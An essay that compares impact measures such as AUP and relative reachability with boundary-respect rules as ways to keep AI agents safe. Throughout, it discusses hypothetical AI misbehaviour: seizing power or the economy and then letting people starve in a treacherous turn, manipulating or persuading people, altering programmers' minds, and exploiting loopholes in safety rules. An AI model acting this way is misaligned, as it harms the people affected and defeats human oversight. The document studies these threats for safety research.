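A stricter measure might catch more of these harms, but it might also stop the agent from doing its job. In *SafeLife 1.0*, agents with larger penalties tended towards inaction and never completed their goals.

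Lindner and colleagues attribute some of this risk to chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. If walking across a room eventually changes the weather, every useful action makes the world very different from the baseline. A high λ then keeps the agent from acting at all, while a low λ lets it act but may no longer deter it from causing a hurricane, because the measure doesn't separate serious harm from ordinary chaotic change. Better prediction makes the agent's paralysis worse, because it foresees more of the consequences of each step. Describing the world more coarsely only partly helps, since the weather is a coarse feature too.

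One proposal is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If it rains on 30% of days whether or not the robot crosses the room, crossing has no impact by this standard, even if crossing determines whether it rains on a particular Tuesday. The people who proposed this knew of no impact measure that worked this way.

Chaos affects AUP less, as Turner has argued, because a different pattern of showers hardly changes what the robot can do. It affects relative reachability more if the states record the weather, because states that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

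A penalty on change can also discourage improvements. If the AI in the chemical plant discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, people would want it to do so, but an impact penalty could give it a reason not to. Schimpf and Fluri consider an AI that has to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, perhaps by melting all the world's graphics processors. They argue that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method cannot by themselves distinguish this intervention from a harmful one of the same size. Turner accepts that AUP restrains well-meaning agents as much as bad ones, and does not expect an AUP agent to secure humanity's future by itself.

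A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post proposes that a blocked agent could ask a person for permission. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent needs feedback. The reply to the commenter was that the agent might have to ask about nearly everything, because almost every decision rules something out, and that people might not understand the plans they were approving.

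A boundary rule would be less restrictive in some of these cases. It would let an agent rearrange an empty desert, because this overrides nobody's decisions. It would still forbid melting the processors if the rule protected their owners' property.

### Does low impact at least prevent catastrophes?

Turner distinguishes between using an impact measure to prevent catastrophes, by stopping an agent from gaining much power, and using it to prevent side effects in general, including broken vases. Turner considers the first use far more important and expects it to require much less information about human values. On this view, agents with bad goals tend to cause catastrophes because control over the future helps with almost any goal, and an agent that takes control leaves people with less. If the penalty for gaining power is large enough, the agent has little reason to do it. AUP may therefore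 prevent a takeover even if it fails to protect Ana's medical records.

In an early discussion of AUP, Turner asked critics for a terrible scenario with little measured impact. He said nobody had produced one yet, though such scenarios might exist. Armstrong later described a hypothetical one, in which the helper could take over while the original agent's penalty stayed at zero. Turner thought this showed a flaw in the formula, which further work might correct, and not in the idea of limiting power.

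Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worried that people might come to depend on AI systems that make the world change faster and faster, until nobody could steer it. This could happen even if no single system accidentally had a large impact. Turner replied that a good impact measure would limit how much each agent could change the world, which might at least slow the process.

Later mathematical work supports part of Turner's argument. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) report that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. They extend the analysis to agents far from optimal. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such theorems are about distributions of goals, so they show that incentives to keep options open are typical but don't prove that any particular goal creates them.

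Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a much larger gap remains. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goal, and an agent that pursues some power may not want enough to disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AI systems are likely to seek power on a catastrophic scale. If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to accept AUP's drawbacks. Turner could still be right that most of the catastrophes that do occur would come from agents gaining power.

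Turner has also become more critical of arguments about optimal policies, and now calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it. This criticism applies directly to AUP, which works by changing the reward. A system trained with the penalty may behave cautiously during training without acquiring a general aversion to power.

Other recent results are closer to Turner's emphasis on restraining what agents can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The paper doesn't show that AUP would constrain an agent by the right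 amount.

The same three researchers also separate catastrophes from lesser harms in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They compare an agent's performance V with two other values. The baseline value V₀ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if

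V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In their gridworld example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that lowered the value by 0.1 would do harm, but only to a degree of about 0.013, while one that halved it to 3.9 would reach a degree of 0.5. The definition supports Turner's view that the broken vase is a different kind of problem from a catastrophe. It doesn't involve power, however, so the gradual loss of everything people had built would count as a catastrophe even if no agent had gained power.

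The gridworld and Game of Life experiments in Turner's thesis provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the agents had few ways, other than disabling an off switch, to gain power over anyone. The results are mainly evidence about ordinary side effects, which Turner considers less important to prevent.

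## Which harms does boundary respect permit?

Under a boundary rule, an AI must not bypass people's senses and choices. It can still harm them through the food and air they depend on, the things they care about, and what they see and hear. Lakin expected such gaps. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asks readers for ways to make an agent unsafe without piercing its membrane, and commenters gave many.

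### Land that belongs to nobody

An AI could mine an island down to bare rock without crossing any person's boundary, if nobody lived or owned anything there and no country claimed it. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that boundaries should protect humans and, to some degree, plants and animals. Such protection might save the island's birds and trees, but not its cliffs or the fossils in them. Relative reachability does better here, because it counts every state with the island intact as lost.

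One fix would be to extend each person's boundary to everything that person cares about. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (Cederborg, 2024) explains why this fails if everyone gets the same protection. Two people may care about the same historical monument and want opposite things done with it, so whatever the AI does will violate one person's boundary or the other's.

davidad has separately proposed that people negotiate over what an AI should do, choosing only among actions that make nobody worse off than if the AI did not exist. Cederborg objects that this would leave nothing to choose from. It takes only two people who regard each other as heretics and find any AI unacceptable unless it punishes heretics. One of them would veto every plan.

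### Starvation without contact

An AI could kill people by emptying the supermarkets or blocking out the sun, as commenters on *Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, 2024) point out. It would not have to touch anyone, and infiltration could stay at zero, because a starving person's body already shows that it is running out of energy, so knowing about the empty shelves would not help predict what the person will do.

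A reply to Lakin's earlier post suggests that boundaries might extend to property, so that destroying food would violate its owner's boundary. But another commenter notes that most people's food belongs to a farmer until they buy it. The farmer can agree to give it up. If an AI bought every farm at a price its owner accepted and covered the fields with solar panels, it would violate nobody's boundary, but the farmers' customers would go hungry.

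davidad's account of piercing doesn't cover this harm either. In the same discussion, davidad says that destroying someone's food sources would almost surely not pierce the boundary, so food would have to join clean air and water among the things that a safety plan specifies separately. This brings back a list, though a more manageable one than a list of forbidden effects. Human bodies need a fairly small number of things, and those needs don't grow as the AI becomes more capable. The list would keep people alive, but it wouldn't give them much more than that.

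Critch's condition that the environment stay hospitable covers starvation more directly, because a dead person no longer follows any decision rule. It adds more protection than the other replies, but it departs furthest from the idea of leaving people alone. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* doesn't assign anyone the job of keeping the environment hospitable. An AI told to do so would have to feed people no matter what caused the shortage.

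An impact measure would catch some of this. AUP would penalize the AI for gaining control of so much land. Relative reachability would penalize the deaths because the AI could not reverse them, but only if the state representation recorded who was alive.

### An economy that stops

A critic commenting on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a slower route to the same result. An AI automates the entire economy and waits until people can no longer run it themselves. Then it stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die. The critic calls this an evil, treacherous turn that would still count as respecting human boundaries.

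A boundary rule permits this harm because the AI causes it by ceasing to help, and the rule doesn't require help. According to davidad, someone who has a cure and doesn't share it with a dying person definitely doesn't pierce any boundary, because leaving out a beneficial action is not a counterfactual impact. The rule also permits the earlier stage if people handed over each job willingly.

Lakin replies that breaking a promise can violate a boundary. If Alice makes Bob a promise, he plans around it, so in a sense she has given him a piece of herself. If she takes it back on terms they never agreed to, she has stolen from him. By the same reasoning, an AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing from them.

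This tentative suggestion is useful, but it extends boundaries from bodies to contracts. Critch's four variables don't identify promises, so someone would have to define what counts as an agreement and what its terms are. The suggestion also protects people only from an AI that made a promise. If the contract allowed the AI to stop after a month's notice, the AI could give notice and then let everyone starve without breaking the contract.

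Whether an impact measure penalizes the withdrawal depends on the baseline. If stopping maintenance means doing nothing, it is the no-op, so its AUP penalty is zero. The deaths would count as impact under the inaction baseline, because people who had never depended on the AI would still know how to run their own economy. The two baselines differed in the same way in the open-door case. AUP would have a better chance of preventing the AI from taking over the economy, since each new factory would make the AI more powerful.

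### Persuasion

Suppose an AI is so persuasive that it can get Ana to sign away her savings whenever it chooses, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to try. The coin determines what she does, as it did when a machine lifted her arm. But the coin's influence now passes through her ears, so infiltration is 0 bits instead of 1.

Critch asks for more than this in a passage on correctability, excerpted in Lakin's compilation. He says that an AI should not mess with people's perceptions in a way that diminishes their autonomy to decide whether to correct it. But the formula cannot distinguish messing with Ana's perceptions from talking to her.

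davidad's account of piercing is an improvement, because it would count an overwhelming stimulus unlike anything people normally encounter. It would not count ordinary manipulation. In davidad's view, offering someone a bad trade that you know they will accept, because of an advertisement they have just seen, is definitely not a violation. Showing them the advertisement yourself might be one, depending on whether its effect fits a model of typical human interactions. But davidad adds that typical advertising is already pretty bad, and calls this a weak point of the whole concept.

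davidad mentions two possible additions. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AIs in a sandbox would check each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. A commenter doubts that anyone would accept such a ban, since advertisers and rival countries profit from persuasion. The other is a test for deception, but it requires a model of people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad considers not entirely accurate.

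A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses doesn't help much if that is enough to take control of you. As a practical solution, the commenter suggests living inside a sealed computation that contains only safe things and takes no outside input, perhaps until you have grown up enough to handle such input. This would protect people from persuasion by cutting them off from everyone else.

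AUP might discourage an AI from gaining lasting influence over Ana, as it might with her medical records, but neither AUP nor relative reachability would penalize the persuasion itself.

### Viruses and cancer

A cell usually lets a virus in, but the infected person never decided to admit it. Whether the infection counts as a violation therefore depends on whose boundary we consider. davidad expected boundaries to protect people from pandemics, so the plan has to use the person's boundary rather than the cell's. A designer has to make that choice, because the formula works equally well for both.

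davidad did not expect the plan to prevent deaths from cancer, since intervening inside the Markov blanket would conflict with preserving it. davidad accepts this limit because the plan aims to prevent catastrophes without needing a full account of ethics.

The line between inside and outside is less clear than this suggests. Nearly all cervical cancers begin with a viral infection, so the cause crosses the patient's boundary years before the cancer appears. One commenter asks whether it is still acceptable to withhold a cure that would stop a disease that is about to violate the patient's boundary. A rule that only forbids the AI from violating boundaries itself would permit this, but a rule that requires it to minimize all violations, whatever their source, would make it provide the cure.

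Impact measures don't require an AI to treat cancer either. If the patient would have died if the AI had done nothing, the death is part of the inaction baseline. AUP might even penalize a cure if the patient's survival changed what the AI could do.

### Many small intrusions

Another commenter imagines an AI that adds a small amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere. One such AI would do little harm, but a billion of them would make the planet uninhabitable.

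Suppose a billion and one AIs each toss a fair coin to decide whether to release a puff of gas. A person's lungs react only if more than half of the AIs release it, and the gas reaches the lungs without passing through the person's perception. The coins together determine whether the lungs react, so they provide 1 bit of information about the reaction, while a single coin provides about 0.46 billionths of a bit. Critch's formula treats the environment as a whole, so it would register the full bit, but a limit on each AI's contribution would permit all of their releases. If the AIs instead released the gas at every step, even Critch's formula would register nothing, because it can't detect an influence that never varies.

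Small intrusions by a single AI can also accumulate over time. An AI that leaks 0.001 bits into a person every second leaks about 31,500 bits in a year. But its average and maximum leak per second are both 0.001 bits, so a limit of 0.01 bits on either would let it continue indefinitely. A limit on the total would eventually stop it, but would also stop an AI whose small leaks did no harm.

A threshold for each substance would also be hard to set. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks how much of a toxin you can give someone before it becomes a violation. The carbon dioxide in your breath seems acceptable, as does, perhaps, a little alcohol, but the commenter could not think of a convincing rule that covers every case.

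Impact measures have a similar problem. If a billion AIs together release far more gas than the lethal dose, removing any one AI's share would still leave a lethal amount. Each AI therefore has almost no impact compared with its own inaction.

### The surgeon

A boundary rule can also forbid too much. davidad uses the example of a surgeon to show that people need a way to open their boundaries, and the critic who described the automated economy uses it to show that intruding can be the ethical thing to do. Lakin answers that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but adds that in many other cases consent does not cancel a violation, and doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart.

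A surgeon treating an unconscious accident victim can't ask for consent and has to judge what the victim would have wanted, but Critch and Lakin hoped that boundaries would make it unnecessary to know people's preferences. Euthanasia raises the opposite problem. One commenter asks whether ending a life is always a violation, even at the person's request, if a bodily boundary exists to keep the person's metabolism going.

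Making the boundary larger or smaller doesn't solve this. A sceptic commenting on Lakin's post argues that, for any definition of a membrane, one could fairly easily find ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it, or else show that the definition is unworkable. If your membrane took in a whole US state, other people would have to cross it all the time, and their membranes would overlap with yours. They would have to rely on your implied consent, which would make the membrane useless. The sceptic offers no proof, and another commenter objects that nobody has shown the claim holds for every possible membrane, but the examples of food and property are consistent with it.

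Relative reachability and AUP add no special penalty for surgery, since they don't treat skin differently from anything else. For the same reason, their penalties don't depend on whether the patient agreed.

### Respecting boundaries or policing them

The same critic argues that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by most standards, although it would have violated his boundary. An AI that only respects boundaries could not do it. Lakin wondered whether the theory might need a principle such as "minimize net boundary violations" but disliked how close this is to utilitarianism and left the question open.

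The choice between respecting and minimizing matters in ordinary cases too. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, one person is going to stab another today. An AI can search people for knives, and searching the attacker would prevent the stabbing. It could search the 50 most likely suspects, with an 80% chance that the attacker is among them, or it could search everyone. Suppose also that a search counts as a violation of size 1 and a stabbing as a violation of size 100.

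| Policy | Violations by the AI | Expected total violations | Expected worst violation of any one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Search 50 suspects | 50 | 70 | 20.8 |
| Search everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

An AI that respects boundaries searches nobody and lets the stabbing happen, while one that minimizes the total searches the 50 suspects, at least 49 of whom are innocent. The night watchman that davidad describes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* would judge the town by its worst-off citizen, so on these numbers it would search everyone, even in a town of ten million. A fixed limit on what the AI itself may do to people would prevent this, but would also allow some of the harm the AI was supposed to stop.

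Critch's formulas don't determine which kind of AI to build. They also don't give the sizes in the example, because infiltration doesn't measure how much an intrusion matters.

Lakin's alternative to a night watchman starts from how violations happen. In Lakin's example, a sword wounds a cat only if there is a sword, it hits the cat, and the cat fails to dodge or resist it. Society can therefore remove threats, prevent contact or strengthen the victim. Lakin's examples of the first two include predictive policing, restricting access to weapons, and fictional societies that eliminate potential psychopaths. An AI that had to minimize violations would have a reason to use all of these.

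Lakin prefers to strengthen the victim where possible, with vaccines, encryption, or AI assistants that filter out manipulation. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares this to raising a child. Parents can keep a child safe by never letting it outside, but they can also help it get better at defending itself.

Giving people better defences involves less policing, but it can also make them more dangerous. A commenter worries that people will use these defences to attack inside someone else's boundary, as they have done with nearly all weapons. Lakin shares the worry but replies that encryption is an exception, because protecting your own data doesn't help you attack anyone else's. Lakin is unsure whether any physical defence has this advantage. Self-defence also wouldn't help people against an AI that had bought all the farmland.

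An impact measure sides with the AI that searches nobody, because the stabbing would have happened without the AI.

### When somebody else builds a dangerous AI

Building a dangerous AI in your own laboratory doesn't cross anyone's boundary until the AI acts. An AI that only respects boundaries would therefore have no reason to stop you, and breaking in to seize your computers would violate your boundary. A night watchman could intervene only if it recognized the danger.

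In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Cederborg argues that protecting everyone's membrane might not be enough. Cederborg imagines that someone builds an AI to enforce membranes and fixes every loophole that humans can find. In this scenario, another project later builds an AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Cederborg believes a small group of fanatics could come to dominate such an AI, which might then aim to hurt a man called Steve for being a heretic.

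The second AI doesn't need to pierce Steve's membrane, because it could create minds that he cares about and hurt them without ever telling him. A rule that protected all minds would close this loophole, and Cederborg grants that designers can patch it. But a clever AI would look for loopholes that no human can think of. Cederborg compares the designers' task to keeping a powerful AI locked in a box that humans built.

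*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* considers a powerful, autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for everyone. It concludes that a membrane can reliably protect Steve from such an AI only if it prevents the AI from wanting to hurt him. The membrane would have to cover the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts. Cederborg doesn't propose a membrane with this feature and says the feature would not be sufficient. An AI with no wish to hurt Steve could still ruin the monument he loves.

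A commenter would rather prevent anyone from building an autonomous AI with a goal of harming people than limit the damage afterwards. Cederborg agrees, and hopes that a list of necessary features might persuade designers to abandon a dangerous project. Designers could reject any membrane that clearly lacks one of these features. They would then have to reject Critch's original definition, at least for such an AI, because it counts developers' choice of the AI's goals as happening in Steve's environment.

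## Is boundary respect the more principled of the two?

Critch and Lakin present boundaries as more fundamental than a safety heuristic. Whether they are right depends on what "principled" means. A rule might be principled because it needs few value judgements, because it corresponds to something real, because one reason explains many of its verdicts, or because a theorem supports it. Boundary respect is strongest at explaining many verdicts with one reason, while AUP needs fewer judgements to compute. No theorem shows that either is safe.

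A principled rule would have a practical advantage, because people who understood it could predict how it would apply to plans unlike any the AI had seen in training. In a discussion on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, one participant suggested that an AI could instead learn which changes people consider important. If 1% of big changes are important, the participant argued, the AI should do at least as well as it would by giving every big change a 1% chance of being important. The reply was that people would have too much to check. Ten people might each manage 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, so nobody would look at a catastrophic act that the AI ranked 1,000th on its list of things to check.

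### Which needs fewer value judgements?

AUP has the advantage here because it can use random auxiliary goals. The designer doesn't have to list what matters or first mark out each protected person, as measuring infiltration requires.

Krakovna doubts that random goals would work in the physical world, where she expects their values to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules. Suppose 1,000 random goals are each worth 10, and only one of them depends on a vase. Breaking the vase lowers that one to 0, so the scaled penalty is 10/10,000, or 0.001. If opening a window changes each of the other 999 by 1, the penalty for opening it is about 0.1, roughly 100 times the penalty for breaking the vase.

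Turner replies that the auxiliary goals can concern what the agent observes instead of the state of the world. Opening a window should barely affect the agent's ability to pursue such goals, while a large gain or loss of power affects its ability to pursue nearly all of them. If this is right, random goals are more useful for detecting changes in the agent's power than for detecting damage such as a broken vase.

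Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general doubt when Turner first proposed AUP. Shah thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do something useful. If a task is worth at most 1 point, a flat penalty of 1.01 for doing anything is value-free and safe, but the agent never acts. Removing the penalty makes the agent useful but unsafe. Shah also imagines a world in which people would have considered losing to an AI at Go a catastrophe. A value-free measure might not have penalized building a Go program, because doing so changes little else.

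Shah strongly suspected that this trilemma holds but had not proved it. Turner answered that AUP picks up some human values indirectly. If people tend to switch off an agent that does things they dislike, doing those things reduces what the agent can expect to achieve, so the penalty rises. Shah replied that an agent relying on this effect is no longer independent of human values. It would also depend on people noticing what the agent was doing.

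The trilemma applies to boundaries too. A rule against piercing any living membrane would favour no species, but an AI nurse couldn't disinfect a wound, because that kills bacteria. If the rule protects only people, the nurse can work, but someone has decided that people count and bacteria don't. That rule would still let the AI starve people, and extending it to cover food requires a further judgement about what people need. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin describes the task as locating "the important boundaries", and a count of bits doesn't show which boundaries are important.

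Still, a rule can depend on a few values without depending on all of them. Krakovna argues that complete independence from human values matters little as long as designing the measure is easier than teaching an AI those values in general. Boundary respect might pass this weaker test. In a comment reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad calls defending the boundaries of sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. Deciding that every person counts is a value judgement, but few people would dispute it.

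### Can observers agree on where a boundary is?

Critch mainly argues that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. In Critch's view, observers can often agree on a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", but they have to infer preferences from behaviour. Critch would therefore define an AI's "box" (the restrictions that confine it to certain output channels) by the information that may flow out of the box. Others have suggested that a well-aligned AI would stay in its box simply because people prefer it to.

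Two observers can both do the arithmetic correctly and still get different numbers of bits, because they may disagree about where a person ends and her environment begins. Suppose Ana keeps her calendar on her phone and always follows it. A robot tosses a coin to decide whether to move tomorrow's appointment from 9 to 10. If the phone is part of her environment, the change reaches her through her eyes, and infiltration is 0. If the phone is part of her memory, the coin toss has directly set part of her viscera, and infiltration is 1 bit.

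Some philosophers would count the phone as inside the boundary. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind has nested boundaries, which sometimes include objects in the environment. So the mathematics alone doesn't put the boundary at the skin. Critics of Friston's theory add that a Markov blanket is part of a statistical model, and that treating it as a physical border confuses the model with the thing it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep controversy over whether boundaries reflect the structure of the world or only the way our minds organize it.

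Critch also redraws boundaries to suit the problem. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who reason identically must each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other, and both will make the same choice. Critch says each should treat her twin as the same organism as herself for that decision, though they are two people for most other purposes, such as surgery.

A critic on LessWrong concludes that boundaries make a poor safety target because they can always move, so their present position has no special status. If Ana's boundary covers whatever she controls, an AI that gradually takes over her calendar and money shrinks that boundary, leaving less that anyone could violate.

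Lakin tries to keep the idea fixed by separating two meanings of "you crossed my boundaries": "you tried to control me" and "you did something I didn't want". Lakin considers control the more serious wrong, such as directly stimulating someone's brain against their will. The critic replies that the two meanings merge to the extent that people can change their own boundaries.

The objection matters less in clear cases, since almost any sensible division puts Ana's brain inside her boundary and the robot outside. It matters much more for phones, property and promises, and a boundary rule has to extend to these to protect people from theft or starvation.

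AUP also depends on viewpoint. Locking the upstairs rooms takes no goals away from a wheeled robot that can't climb stairs, but it stops a walking robot from pursuing any goal there. Turner once hoped for a definition of impact that humans, aliens and even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life would agree on, though he later abandoned the list of criteria that included this requirement.

Power is the best candidate for something real that AUP measures. Turner gives the example of a promotion, where the extra cash would help with many goals but the new position matters only to someone who wants it. AUP is meant to detect changes like the extra cash. Power in this sense doesn't depend on anyone's particular values, but AUP's formula measures it only from one agent's standpoint.

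### Does one rule explain the examples?

Lakin has claimed that respecting the membranes of sovereign agents captures all or almost all of what seems bad in the examples on Arbital's page about low-impact agents. The page describes harm that an AI might do despite an impact measure, or because of one, and some effects that a good measure should allow. The table tests Lakin's claim, starting with boundaries around people's bodies and minds.

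| Example | Does a boundary rule give the right verdict? |
|---|---|
| Enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron until it overflows | Only if property counts |
| Tiny machines paint cars pink, then keep replicating and eat bystanders | Yes |
| An AI cures cancer, then kills people to keep the death rate unchanged | Yes |
| It alters its programmers' minds so that they act as if it had done nothing | Yes |
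| It freezes all matter in place | Yes |
| It shuts down a nuclear plant in a way that releases radioactivity | Yes, if the radiation reaches people |
| It causes a hurricane, since any action disturbs the weather anyway | Yes, if people are in the way |
| It impairs people's sight so that they don't notice the pink cars | In Critch's words, but not by the formula |
| It influences its programmers to give it tasks with less impact | In Critch's words, but not by the formula |
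| It builds random hostile AIs to offset a fall in the risk from such AIs | Only if it is responsible for what they do |
| It takes control of the weather so that its later actions won't disturb it | No, if this harms nobody |
| It spreads across uninhabited galaxies to keep them as they would have been | No |
| Patients notice that they are cured, and hospitals lose income | Yes, it allows this |

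The rule handles about half of these examples without additions. It does best with the pink cars. The Arbital page asks how to distinguish people noticing the new colour from machines continuing to replicate, without calling one effect good and the other bad. A boundary rule can distinguish them because the colour reaches people through their eyes, while the machines eat through their skin.

Boundary respect also avoids a loophole that the page describes for two AIs that back each other up. An impact measure would show almost no impact from either one, because the other would have done the same work in its place. Infiltration is measured without a baseline, so harm the AIs do to people's bodies still counts.

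The other examples are harder for boundary respect to handle. Damage to people's eyes needn't count as infiltration, because the eyes are part of perception, though davidad's version would count it. Protecting the room with the cauldron requires boundaries around property, but then painting all the cars pink is a violation unless every owner agrees. That might be the right verdict, but painting the cars is the assigned task on the Arbital page. Even property rights wouldn't protect the galaxies, because nobody owns them.

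Lakin derives four rules from membranes: don't kill people, don't control them, don't interfere in their problems without permission, and don't coddle them. The rule against coddling doesn't follow from davidad's account, in which giving people free food they would have bought anyway probably violates no boundary.

People plan with simplified models of the world. Critch argues that an AI that makes those models inaccurate also commits a kind of boundary violation, because people can no longer choose the effects they want to have. This would explain what is wrong with an AI that makes the world incomprehensible. But railways also made people's ideas about the length of a journey badly out of date, and few would call that a violation. As the idea of a boundary violation is stretched to cover more cases, it relies more on a separate judgement about which ones are bad.

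The philosopher William D'Alessandro has pointed out that this kind of rule resembles libertarian deontology, which holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would produce better results. Philosophers have debated such views at least since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s, and D'Alessandro urged Lakin and others to read that literature before starting from scratch. davidad acknowledged that his term "night watchman" comes from Nozick.

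D'Alessandro mentions a debate about the difference between non-interference and non-domination. A master who never interferes with a slave still dominates him, because the master could interfere at any time. An AI that could override everyone but never did would dominate them in the same way, yet its infiltration score would be zero. AUP would penalize it for gaining that power. On this point, AUP comes closer than boundary respect to non-domination, an established ideal of freedom, even though only boundary respect is built around people.

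Another critic, in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, argues that no finite set of such rules could ensure humanity's survival, and that following only the rule "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia. The critic bases this on a view of ethics as a style of behaviour that many theories can describe. The gaps in the table are more direct evidence, though they show only that this particular rule is incomplete.

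### What would a theorem have to show?

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* conjectures that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm when living systems form colonies. Critch calls this "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here", reasoning that groups can more easily agree on preferences that everyone can express in shared terms, such as information and causation. Critch's example is the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

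Critch had earlier given a reason from bargaining theory. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem depend on what each side gets if the talks fail. In practice, one side can threaten the other's fallback during the talks. Norms such as "don't attack people" and "mind your own business" protect that fallback, so either side can safely leave the talks. Respect for boundaries would then help any group whose members have to bargain with each other.

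A theorem along these lines would explain why the norm is common, but an AI powerful enough to take what it wants might have little need to bargain. The theorem also wouldn't show that the resulting boundaries were good, since many societies have coordinated on laws that treated some people as property.

Consent would need its own theory. People open a boundary when they let others change their preferences. Bayes' theorem describes how beliefs should change in response to evidence, but Critch knows of no similar rule for when people should let others change their preferences. Critch suggests looking at embryos, whose cells build a body partly by opening channels to one another.

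AUP has theorems, but they don't settle which approach is more principled either. An early version used every computable goal as an auxiliary goal. Turner proved a result about this version, which he interprets to mean that no complete plan can advance the agent's own goal without changing its ability to pursue others. Shah took the same result to show only that the penalty biases the agent towards doing nothing. Under either interpretation, the result doesn't guarantee that catastrophes receive larger penalties than useful plans, and neither do the later theorems about power.

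### What should the agent have done instead?

To say that someone caused harm, we usually compare what happened with what would have happened if they had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, and the default outcome is what would have followed from some default action.

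They apply it to a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, while the risky one kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10% of the total.

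The result depends on the default action, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. When a doctor does nothing even though guidelines require treatment, they compare the outcome with what would have happened if the doctor had treated the patient. For a bystander with no duty to help, they compare the outcome with what would have happened if the bystander had done nothing.

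Lakin proposes that membranes can supply these defaults. Alice can't control Bob's actions, so unless they have agreed otherwise, all she can do is mind her own business. Lakin calls this individual sovereignty. A limited number of agreements then add duties, such as a doctor's duty to a patient who pays for treatment.

Lakin imagined a mule farmer and a doctor who each meet a man having a heart attack. Nobody would expect the farmer to save him, but people would expect the doctor to try. Suppose the man lives if he gets help and dies otherwise, his survival is worth 1, and nobody helps.

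| Who does nothing | Default under Lakin's proposal | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer, where the law requires no help | Leave him alone | 0 |
| A doctor who has agreed to treat him | Treat him | 1 |
| An off-duty doctor who has never met him, where the law requires no help | Leave him alone | 0 |
| A farmer who could call an ambulance, where the law requires it | Call an ambulance | 1 |

The proposal gives the expected verdicts in the first two rows. In the third, many people would still blame the doctor, because the doctor knows what to do. Lakin's rule treats a doctor and a farmer the same unless an agreement or a law distinguishes them, so the doctor's skill alone makes no difference.

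The fourth row shows how heavily boundary respect depends on agreements. Lakin says that people "agree" to a duty to rescue by living in a society that has one. By that standard, residents would also have agreed to a law that let an AI search their homes. The membrane is only a starting point, and most of the defaults that anyone would argue about come from custom and law.

Other research gives some support to Lakin's division between a general default and added duties. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for identifying which AI agents caused an accident, treats a failure to act as a possible cause by linking it to a duty. But a single default may not suit every action. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) suggests assuming that an AI may walk or sit unless someone objects, but may not share certain user information unless someone permits it.

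People also take their defaults from what others usually do, and a membrane contains no information about that. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger on judgements of negligence. Participants judged someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more harshly on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took it than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

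Even knowing everyone's agreements wouldn't always settle the default. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines by giving a risky drug, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The harm is zero compared with what the doctor was supposed to do, but greater than zero compared with no treatment. Both answers are correct, because the first is about the doctor's conduct and the second is about the drug. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) similarly treats a dispute over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain as a dispute over the right default. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) concludes that there is often no single correct notion of harm, and that choosing a baseline can be a moral decision.

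A boundary rule sometimes has an advantage because it needs no default outcome for comparison. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob would have lost them anyway, so a simple comparison shows no harm. The theft still violates a boundary rule that covers property.

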